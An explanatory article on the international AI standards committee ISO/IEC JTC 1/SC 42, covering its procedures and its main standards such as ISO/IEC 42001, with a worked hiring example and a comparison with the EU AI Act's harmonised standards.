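# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: the international committee for AI standards and what it has produced

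## What is SC 42, and how does it make a standard?

SC 42, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence (AI). ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are Geneva-based organisations whose members are national standards bodies. IEC deals with electrical and electronic technology, and ISO with nearly everything else. Computing falls under both, so they share a joint technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. SC 27 covers information security, for example, and SC 42, created in 2017, covers AI.

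A country takes part through its national body, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in the United Kingdom or SAC in China. Each country has one vote in JTC 1 and its subcommittees, even if separate organisations represent it in ISO and in IEC. Neither ISO nor IEC can make anyone follow a standard, so a company has to follow one of SC 42's only if a law, a contract or a regulator requires it.

### Founding and structure

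JTC 1 created SC 42 at its 32nd plenary meeting, in Vladivostok in 2017, and in the same resolution appointed Wael William Diab, of the United States, as chair. The boards that supervise technical work in ISO and IEC had to approve the decision, and ISO's board had comments. According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), delegates responded at SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, with a resolution adding societal concerns to the programme of work. ISO's board approved it, and ratification was complete that May. IEC did not need to act again because its original approval already covered societal concerns. The Beijing meeting also endorsed the transfer of JTC 1's older big data work to SC 42, which is why the AI catalogue now includes several big data standards.

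SC 42 writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose fields now involve AI, such as health informatics or industrial control. It advises them through joint working groups, which now outnumber its ordinary working groups. A convenor runs each group. The countries in the table come from the officers' list of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and the appointments for 2025–2027 come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

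| Group | Subject | Partner committee | Convenor's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | none | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | none | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | none | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | none | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | none | China |
| JWG 1 | Governance of AI | JTC 1/SC 40 | disbanded in 2022, work complete |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI | JTC 1/SC 7 | United Kingdom (both convenors) |
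| JWG 3 | Health informatics | ISO/TC 215 | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | IEC/SC 65A | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | ISO/TC 37 | France and South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | ISO/CASCO | Switzerland and Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial services | ISO/TC 68 | formed after the 2024 list |

ANSI holds the secretariat, which circulates drafts, compiles the comments on them and keeps projects on schedule. According to ISO's page for the committee, Diab's term as chair runs to the end of 2027. It should be his last, because the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (2026), the procedural rulebook, limit anyone to nine years as chair of the same committee. As the secretariat, ANSI will nominate his successor, who must be approved by two-thirds of the JTC 1 members voting. The rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from outside their own country.

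The chair has no vote, and both the chair and the secretariat must set aside any national position. But the chair decides whether a draft has reached consensus, and the rules leave considerable room for judgement in that decision.

### Size and programme

National bodies join a committee as either participating members (P-members) or observing members (O-members). P-members must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, and ISO or IEC will demote any that persistently fail to do so. O-members receive the documents and may comment on them. In September 2025, SC 42 reported 49 P-members and 26 O-members, about 15% more countries than a year earlier, with over 800 experts among them. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, 17 of them new that year.

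By June 2026, ISO's catalogue for the committee listed 43 current documents and 49 in development. SC 42's earlier count of 61 projects may have included preliminary items, which the catalogue doesn't show, so the programme has not necessarily shrunk. The committee meets in full twice a year. For the 17th plenary, in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026, the hosts expected more than 35 national bodies, roughly half the member countries, and over 250 experts, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

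Ideas for new work come from national bodies, a yearly planning exercise in each working group, open workshops and a collection of more than 185 use cases. In SC 42's business plan, WG 2 aimed to take up data management for AI agents within 12 months, while WG 5 placed a "potential AGI related topic" five years or more away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task.

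### Requirements, guidance and types of document

An International Standard can contain requirements, guidance or both. Requirements are written with "shall", and an auditor can check whether an organisation meets them. Guidance is written with "should", and an organisation cannot be certified for following it. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, sets requirements, while ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, provides guidance.

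SC 42 also publishes two lesser kinds of document. It uses a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or when a draft did not win enough votes to become a full standard. A TS may contain requirements, and two TSs may offer competing solutions to the same problem as long as neither conflicts with an existing standard. A technical report (TR) provides only information and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. The number of published documents is therefore a poor guide to how much of SC 42's work anyone can audit.

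### From proposal to publication

A single edition of the Directives, the rulebook, replaced the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements on 5 October 2026, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) announced. Most of SC 42's publications went through the same main stages under the older texts.

A project starts with a proposal, which may come from a national body, another committee or certain outside organisations. The P-members vote on it by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. To pass, the proposal needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also promise to provide experts. A vote against counts only if the country gives a reason.

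A working group then writes a working draft. P-members appoint most of the group's experts, who serve in a personal capacity and not as delegates. The group works by consensus. When it is satisfied with the draft, the secretariat sends a committee draft to all P-members and O-members, who have eight to 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment.

At this point the chair ordinarily judges whether there is consensus without holding a vote. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained, and if it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, though they need not succeed. A country that thinks the committee has broken the rules can appeal.

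The decisive vote comes at the enquiry stage. The draft, now a draft International Standard (DIS), goes to every national body in ISO and IEC for 12 weeks, whether or not that body belongs to SC 42. It passes on two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments. Which of the two conditions is stricter depends on the O-members' votes. If all 49 P-members vote and nobody else does, the two-thirds rule allows 16 votes against but the quarter rule allows only 12, so 13 countries can stop the draft. If the 26 O-members also vote, all in favour, the quarter rule allows 18 votes against, but the two-thirds rule still allows only 16 from P-members, so it takes 17 P-members to stop the draft.

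Only the P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds for a document from a joint working group. ISO's technical management board decided this in 2026, as the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) explained to its members. SC 42 leads most of its joint groups, so the ruling generally favours its members over those of its partner committees.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes, the chair normally sends a final draft (FDIS) to the national bodies for a six-week vote on the same two conditions, after which nobody may alter its technical content. Lesser documents go through a shorter process. A technical specification needs one eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, while a technical report needs only a simple majority.

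Time limits have become stricter. ISO (2026) told its committees that from October 2026 every project must reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically. A full standard or amendment can have one extension of up to 12 months. SC 42 was used to more flexibility. At Versailles it backed a nine-month extension for ISO/IEC 42102, a classification of AI methods, despite the United Kingdom's objection.

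### An example: generative AI in the vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's vocabulary of AI terms, appeared in 2022. WG 1 has since been preparing an amendment. The German version of the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), consists of added terms for generative AI.

In April 2024 the delegates in Seoul put the amendment to the vocabulary on a 36-month schedule. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) gives target dates of 26 October 2025 for the committee draft and 26 October 2026 for publication, which implies a start in October 2023. The delegates also asked for the amendment to be free of charge, as they had earlier asked for the vocabulary itself. At Versailles in October 2024, WG 1 set aside four sessions for it and a companion amendment on machine learning systems, according to SC 42's timetable.

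The drafting went faster than planned. BSI published the British draft for comment, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), on 25 August 2025, so the text had reached the enquiry stage two months before the deadline for the previous stage. The vote closed on 17 November.

The amendment, a set of definitions, then slowed down. In June 2026 it was still at stage 40.60, the code for a closed enquiry vote, presumably while WG 1 worked through the comments. The October target has most likely passed without publication, since the European record of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) lists the amendment as unpublished, with a date of 17 March 2027. That would be nearly five months late and about three years and five months after the project started. Under the new time limit, a project of that age would have had to reach its final stage by 26 October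 2026 or use its extension.

SC 42 registered a second amendment to the same vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025), on 26 October 2025, while the vote on the first was still open.

### Who shapes the work

Only national bodies can vote, so they hold the formal power, but much of the practical influence lies with the experts who write the drafts, many of whom work for companies. A company has no seat of its own and takes part in SC 42 through the national body of a country where it is active, or through an association. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes a meeting on international AI standards in Beijing on 8 April 2026. Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Ant Group attended, along with officials from three government departments.

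Governments also make proposals. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, and its enterprise agency proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, and presented it at the April plenary as a new international standard. ISO's catalogue lists it as an early-stage technical specification, which is less than a full international standard.

Outside organisations take part as liaisons. Those in category A may comment, attend meetings, appoint experts and propose projects, but they cannot vote. In June 2026 ISO named 25 of them, including the OECD, the European Commission, UNESCO, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI. The European Parliament is one of three in category C, whose members work inside a single working group and cannot lead a project. All liaisons must be non-profit, so an AI developer cannot become one in its own name. Liaisons can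 have real influence. At Seoul, for example, the committee backed Eric Sutherland of the OECD as editor of a proposed AI vocabulary for healthcare.

Outsiders see little of the bargaining. Journalists may not attend meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on others' positions. However, the resolutions record objections, and they show that a few large countries cannot stop a project simply by opposing it. At Versailles, Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed a ballot on guidance for the quality of generative AI output. The ballot went ahead, and by June 2026 the guidance was a registered project.

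China's role in developing AI standards is hard to measure. On 24 November 2026, its State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of these are "foundational and common" standards, on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors. The administration did not define "led", and the Directives have no such status for countries. The nearest equivalents are proposing a project, leading or editing it, and convening the group that writes it.

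The report also doesn't name SC 42, ISO or IEC. If all 29 were SC 42's, China would have led nearly a third of the 92 documents and projects in the June catalogue. The record of posts suggests a smaller share. When the committee reappointed its editors in October 2024, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each had four of the 27 posts listed. China had two, for documents on the controllability of AI systems and on knowledge engineering. That list omits new nominations, which for China included an editor for a framework for describing machine learning models and a co-editor, with an American, for a standard on measuring performance. China also convenes WG 5. Even so, the 29 probably include work in other committees, such as those for security or user interfaces, or count proposals and shared roles as leadership.

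One item, a guideline on the risks of generative AI, does seem to belong to SC 42. The administration said that China and several other countries had jointly developed it, and called it the first international standards proposal on governing the technology. It appears to be ISO/IEC TS 25568, a technical specification that was a committee draft in June 2026. Judging by its title, it will offer guidance rather than requirements.

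## What do its main AI standards ask of an organisation?

Most organisations that want to govern their AI by SC 42's standards need three of them. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check. Two newer documents support ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditing bodies. All five are voluntary, though a customer may refuse to buy from a supplier that has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

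### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022) is a 60-page vocabulary for AI that lets a buyer, a supplier and an auditor mean the same thing by a word in a contract. It also provides terms for other standards. ISO offers it for free, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs.

The vocabulary defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for "human-defined objectives". This broad definition includes expert systems, which apply knowledge collected from human specialists, so an old program that scores loan applicants by hand-written rules may count, just as a chatbot does. The vocabulary also defines artificial general intelligence more broadly than usual, as any AI system that handles a wide range of tasks satisfactorily, which today's leading chatbots arguably do already. According to a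 note, people often use the term for systems that can do everything a human can.

The vocabulary calls a system "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Software that books flights or screens job applicants on its own is only "automated". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) dismiss autonomy in this sense as science fiction and instead use "full autonomy" for the vocabulary's fifth level of automation. But the EU AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, so a company that works with both texts has to keep track of which meaning applies.

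The vocabulary also names the parties involved with an AI system, such as its producer, provider, customers and subjects (the people it affects). It divides the system's life into stages from inception to retirement. The other standards rely on these terms. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, requires an organisation to determine its role, because a company that builds a model needs to control different things from one that rents it.

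### Risk as the effect of uncertainty

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000 (*Risk management — Guidelines*, 2018), to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. If a hospital buys software to read scans, the chance that it finds more tumours than expected and the chance that it misses some are both risks under this definition.

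Many people use "risk" only for possible harm, as do some other standards and the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), which is the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 and has the same text, warns that the difference often causes confusion. The difference matters because the objectives are normally the organisation's own. An organisation could overlook a harm to outsiders that doesn't affect any of its objectives, which is one reason why the AI standards repeatedly tell organisations to consider individuals and society as well.

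ISO 31000 describes risk management as a cycle. The organisation first decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could happen, analyses the consequences and likelihood, and compares the result with the limits it set. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it, for example by changing the system, adding a human check or abandoning the project. It then monitors the outcome, keeps records and starts again when something changes.

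ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice where AI makes a difference. Often it adds nothing. For three of the eight principles of risk management, it has no specific guidance on AI. The additions elsewhere are more useful:

- The organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI.
- It should talk to the groups that a system may affect, who may be more numerous than it first thought.
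- It should manage risk at the level of each AI project, because some systems are complex, opaque and unpredictable.
- If AI replaces an existing system, it can compare the risks of the two.

All of this is guidance. ISO states that ISO 31000 cannot be used for certification, so ISO does not recognise a company's claim to be "ISO 31000 certified".

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard against which organisations can be certified. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. According to the summary on ISO's sales page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the standard deals with the governance of an organisation rather than the details of specific AI applications. It therefore sets requirements for policies, responsibilities, assessments and records.

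ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company that already meets one of those can extend its existing system, using the same internal auditors and much of the same paperwork. In ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the requirements begin at clause 4.

**Clause 4 (context)** requires the organisation to work out what its AI systems are for and which internal and external issues, including the law, affect its AI management. The organisation must identify the interested parties, find out what they require and decide which of those requirements the management system will address. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant. It must define the scope of the management system in writing, and the scope can be a single part of a larger company.

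**Leadership (clause 5).** Top management must adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. It must also provide the resources the system needs and make someone responsible for ensuring that the system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. If the scope covers only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division.

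Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what is particular to AI. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assess its risks against them. Repeated assessments must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results". Each assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation and, where applicable, the likelihood of those consequences. The organisation must then plan how to treat the risks, assess the impact of its AI systems on people, set objectives and plan any changes to the management system.

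**Support (clause 7).** The organisation needs adequate resources, competent staff who are aware of the policy, arrangements for communication and controlled documents.

**Clause 8 (operation)** requires the organisation to carry out its plans, including the processes for risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment that it designed under an earlier clause.

**Performance evaluation (clause 9).** The organisation monitors and measures how well its management system works, conducts internal audits and has management review the results.

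Under clause 10 (Improvement), an organisation that fails to meet a requirement has to correct the mistake and also take corrective action, which means removing the cause so that the failure does not recur.

ISO describes the overall approach of ISO/IEC 42001 as a "Plan-Do-Check-Act" method. The standard incorporates only one other document, the vocabulary, into its requirements. Its notes mention ISO/IEC 23894 as a source of guidance, so an organisation may manage its risks differently and still conform.

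### Controls and impact assessments

A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a policy, a technical device or a human check. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists reference controls, including ones for establishing an AI policy and allocating roles. Annex B explains how to implement them.

Annex A is a formal part of the standard, but its controls are not all compulsory. The organisation decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with the annex to check that it hasn't missed any. It may leave out a listed control if neither its risk assessment nor an external requirement makes it necessary. It may also need controls that are not in the annex, which it can design itself or take from elsewhere.

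The result is the statement of applicability, a list of the necessary controls with reasons for including or excluding each one. This is probably the most informative document for judging a certified organisation, since two companies with the same certificate can have quite different lists. Outsiders may not get to see it, because the organisation is only required to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

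The AI system impact assessment is separate from the risk assessment, which starts from the organisation's objectives. The impact assessment starts from the people and societies that a system may affect, and it must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation can use the findings in its risk assessment, but it cannot skip the impact assessment even if the system poses little risk to the business.

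ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on how to carry out such an impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the assessment, but following ISO/IEC 42005 is optional, even though ISO sells the two as a package. ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001 as a whole, was at an early stage in June 2026, two and a half years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published.

### Audit and certification

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, often a commercial firm, because ISO does not certify organisations itself. The certification body may be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has recognised it as competent. A customer who is shown a certificate should therefore check who issued it and whether the issuer is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

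ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies, not for the organisations they audit. SC 42 listed it among its publications for the year to September 2025, so any certificate issued in the first months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out predates SC 42's own rules for auditors.

DQS, a certification body, describes a two-stage independent audit, followed by a certificate if the organisation conforms and then by periodic surveillance audits. Typically, the first stage checks whether the documents are in order and the organisation is ready, and the second checks whether people do what the documents describe. Surveillance audits are meant to catch a system set up mainly to pass the first audit.

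### An invented example: screening job applications

Suppose a firm receives 40,000 job applications a year. Its AI system rejects 30,000 and passes the other 10,000 to recruiters. The firm and the figures are invented.

The firm calls a rejection wrongful if a trained recruiter would have let the application through. Its management sets a risk criterion by deciding to tolerate no more than 300 wrongful rejections a year, or 1% of all rejections.

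To assess the risk, recruiters reread 1,500 randomly chosen rejections without seeing the AI's scores. They disagree with 45, or 3%, which suggests about 900 wrongful rejections a year, three times the tolerance. The sample is large because the standard requires a method that can give comparable results when repeated. Three wrongful rejections in a sample of 100 would also be 3%, but the true rate could then plausibly be from under 1% to over 8%.

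In the impact assessment, the firm examines who was wrongly rejected. Of the 1,500 applicants in the sample, 150 had taken a career break of more than a year, and 18 of them (12%) were wrongly rejected, compared with 27 of the other 1,350 (2%). Many of those with career breaks are likely to be parents or people who have been ill, so the firm may also have a discrimination problem. The firm also identifies a foreseeable misuse in the assessment. Recruiters might use the AI's scores to rank the 10,000 applicants who got through, although nobody has tested the scores for that purpose.

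The firm chooses three controls. It retrains the system without information about career breaks, hides the scores from recruiters, and has them reread the 6,000 rejections closest to the cut-off. At three minutes each, the rereading takes 300 hours a year. A new sample of 1,500 final rejections then contains 12 wrongful ones, or 0.8%, which suggests about 235 a year. This is below the limit, but the sample is small enough that the true figure could still be above 300. The designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. In the statement of applicability, the firm includes its three controls and leaves out one for outside suppliers of AI because it built the system itself.

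In the first stage of the audit, the auditor reads these documents and finds them complete. In the second, the auditor asks for the rereading records and finds that recruiters stopped rereading for two months in the summer, when half the team was on holiday, so about 1,000 applications missed their second reading. The firm has to deal with both the backlog and its cause, so it trains replacements and sets an alert for when rereading falls behind. It then receives its certificate. When the auditor returns a year later, the summer records are among the first things to check.

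A second firm might have the same AI system and number of applications, but tolerate 1,200 wrongful rejections a year. It runs the same test and also estimates 900. Since this is within its limit, it records the risk, has its managers accept it and doesn't pay for any rereading. It still has to address the impact on applicants with career breaks, but it may use a lighter measure, such as an appeals channel. If its records are in order, it can be certified too, even though it may wrongly reject nearly four times as many people as the first firm.

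This is possible because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have risk criteria but lets it decide what they are. But the risk assessment must align with the organisation's AI policy, so an auditor could object if the second firm's policy promised to consider every qualified applicant fairly. The policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones.

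Nannini and colleagues classify an AI agent that screens CVs for recruitment as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings a full set of legal obligations. They note that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers automated decision-making, is also relevant. This could require the second firm to involve a person in its rejections, whatever its own risk tolerance. Discrimination law may also limit a firm's freedom in how it treats career breaks. An organisation therefore has the most freedom to set its own risk criteria where there is little law or nobody enforces it.

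### What a certificate is worth

An accredited certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found that an organisation's AI management system met the requirements. These include making someone responsible for AI risk, assessing that risk by a repeatable method, and having a process for correcting failures. Many organisations that use AI could not show that they do these things, and a customer with hundreds of suppliers cannot check them all itself.

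An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify an AI model or product. An applicant could not learn from either firm's certificate how often the system makes mistakes, and the standard notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. A certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text, according to ISO's European edition, but adoption alone does not give a standard legal effect under the Act.

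The scope of a certificate is particularly important when the holder is a large AI developer. The standard allows "organisation" to mean only the part within the scope, so a company could certify the division that sells a chatbot to businesses and leave out the research group that trains its next model. A press release would use the same company name for both. A customer should ask for the exact wording of the scope and, if possible, the statement of applicability.

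It is harder to tell whether certification makes AI safer or fairer. ISO's sales page lists "cost savings and efficiency gains" among the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001 but cites no study. The standard is also less than three years old, so there has been little time to observe its effects. Comparing certified companies with others would not show whether certification helps, since well-run companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. A convincing study would have to follow similar companies, starting before any were certified, and count outcomes such as wrongful rejections in hiring, which companies rarely publish.

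## Why did the EU AI Act need standards other than SC 42's?

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must ensure, for example, that these systems are suitably accurate and that humans can oversee them effectively, but the Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985.

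SC 42 had already published standards on several of these subjects when the Act became law. The European Commission still asked for new ones, mainly because SC 42's standards help an organisation govern its AI, while the Act regulates each system that a provider puts on the market.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The Commission begins the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national bodies of 34 countries: the 27 EU members and seven others, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The United States, China and Japan vote in SC 42 but not in JTC 21.

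The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking a system against the law.

JTC 21 drafts the standards. According to the European Commission, its officials attend the meetings and point out problems early but do not write the text. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which requirements of the Act.

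From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise. The presumption covers only those requirements, so following a standard on logging doesn't protect a provider whose system is inaccurate.

Even harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show in another way that it complies, which usually costs more. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives the example of radio equipment. There were no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity obligations until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their products themselves.

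### When Europe adopts an SC 42 text

CEN and CENELEC have adopted several of SC 42's documents. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists, among others, the vocabulary (EN ISO/IEC 22989), the guidance on risk management (EN ISO/IEC 23894) and a quality model for AI systems (EN ISO/IEC 25059). "EN" marks a European standard, which the national bodies in CEN and CENELEC must also adopt as a national one. Harmonised standards carry the same letters, so they are easy to confuse with other European standards.

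EU law defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted on the basis of a Commission request to support EU legislation. Its text may be new or come from an international standard, so an SC 42 text could become a harmonised standard. It would create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission had cited it.

ISO/IEC 23894 could not give a presumption of conformity in its present form because it contains only guidance. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, rules out such documents. Some of JTC 21's own documents have no legal effect either. StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* describes a planned guide to the harmonised standards that will not itself lead to a presumption of conformity.

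Chinese sources claim that European bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, one of SC 42's data quality standards. Adoption would make it a European standard but would not show that it satisfies the Act. The JRC expects data standards for the Act to address the risks identified for each system, not only an organisation's broader objectives.

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 makes it easy for ISO and CEN to share texts, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does the same for IEC and CENELEC. Under these agreements, one side can lead the drafting while both vote on the same text in parallel, or the European side can adopt a finished international standard. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, lists "international first" as a principle of this cooperation.

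The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, carried the joint designation prEN ISO/IEC so that a single text could become both an international and a European standard. Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that by autumn 2025 the experts had reached consensus on the draft, but the ballot had not yet opened. Logging suits joint work because much of it, such as recording times, software versions and users' actions, depends little on national law. But the Act also requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor compliance, so the Commission would still have to check the text against the Act before citing it.

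JTC 21 chose to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards itself, rather than jointly with ISO and IEC, because of the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

### Where SC 42's texts fell short

The JRC's 2023 *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of what the Act required, and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps. A 2024 JRC brief explains why SC 42's texts could not easily close the remaining gaps.

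One problem is that ISO/IEC 23894 ties risk to the organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The hypothetical firm that tolerated 1,200 wrongful rejections a year might see little risk in them as long as it filled every post. Under the Act's definition, they are a risk because they harm the applicants.

The Act's definition of risk is nearly the same as the one in Guide 51, ISO and IEC's own international guide to writing safety standards. Both follow the tradition of product safety.

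The European approach doesn't produce a fixed limit on wrongful rejections either. The JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to require providers to show that their chosen thresholds are appropriate and that their risk-management measures work when tested. The firm might still choose 1,200, but it would have to justify that figure by its effect on applicants.

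A second difficulty is that SC 42's main standards deal with organisations, but the JRC wants standards that follow each product from conception through use on the market. The JRC also noted in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

Finally, the Act needs requirements that someone can check. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives several reasons why these are hard to write for AI, including its stochastic behaviour, its dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. A machine standard can specify the width of a gap in a safety guard, but no comparable figure would suit both a system that screens CVs and one that detects falls. The JRC proposes clear requirements for how providers choose, test and document their measures, which leaves much to the judgement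 of providers and whoever checks their work.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 compared

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. SC 42 already had a management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but according to Smith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act. The JRC agreed, although it thought some clauses could be useful. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. The comparison below uses the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents in part.

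| Subject | Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with the Act | Governance of AI under the organisation's own policy and objectives | Compliance with the Act, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Scope | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Whatever part of an organisation it chooses, as a provider or user of AI | A defined set of a provider's AI systems |
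| Legal compliance | A strategy for complying with the Act | A commitment to meet applicable requirements | A documented strategy that covers the Act's essential requirements |
| Design and testing | Design controls, with tests before, during and after development | Reference controls that the organisation may leave out with reasons | Clauses on design, development, verification and validation |
| Data | Procedures for all data operations before the system goes on the market | Reference controls, again with room to leave some out | A data management strategy |
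| Risk | The risk management system required by Article 9 | Assessment against the organisation's own criteria | Probability and severity of harm |
| After release | Post-market monitoring | Monitoring of the management system, plus a reference control for AI systems in operation | Post-market monitoring |
| Serious incidents | Reporting to the authorities | A reference control on informing users | A clause on reporting serious incidents |
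| Responsibility | An accountability framework for managers and staff | Roles assigned by top management | Roles, responsibilities and authorities |

The draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as compliance with the regulatory requirements, whereas the ISO 9001 definition includes what customers expect. Under the draft, a product that satisfies its customers can still be of poor quality.

The treatment of controls is probably the biggest practical difference. Smith explains that a harmonised standard cannot let the provider choose from a list of controls, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does. Under the draft, providers may meet a legal requirement with a harmonised standard, another standard or their own technical solution (the draft's example is a company that develops its own solution for a fall detector). But they cannot decide that an applicable requirement is unnecessary.

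The draft of EN 18286 also handles scope differently from ISO/IEC 42001. Both let "organisation" mean part of a larger company, but the draft requires the provider to determine which AI systems its quality management system covers. A buyer can then ask whether a particular product is covered.

The two standards still have much in common. The draft takes its definitions of machine learning terms from SC 42's vocabulary and many of its management terms from ISO's rulebook, but it takes its definition of an AI system from the Act. One annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider may add the new requirements to an existing quality management system.

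### The case against separate standards

A company that sells recruitment software in Europe and Japan may need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers and EN 18286 for the Act. Both standards involve policies, roles, competent staff, records and reviews, so the company may pay for some of the same work twice. A small company will find this harder to afford. If other countries wrote their own standards too, exporters would face a different management standard in each market, which international standards are meant to prevent.

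Drafting separate standards also takes up experts' time, and Smith lists the standards organisations' limited resources among the causes of Europe's delays. It may also be unfair to suppliers from countries outside CEN and CENELEC, who may have to follow standards on which their national bodies could not vote. The Commission itself says European standardisation relies "preferably" on international standards.

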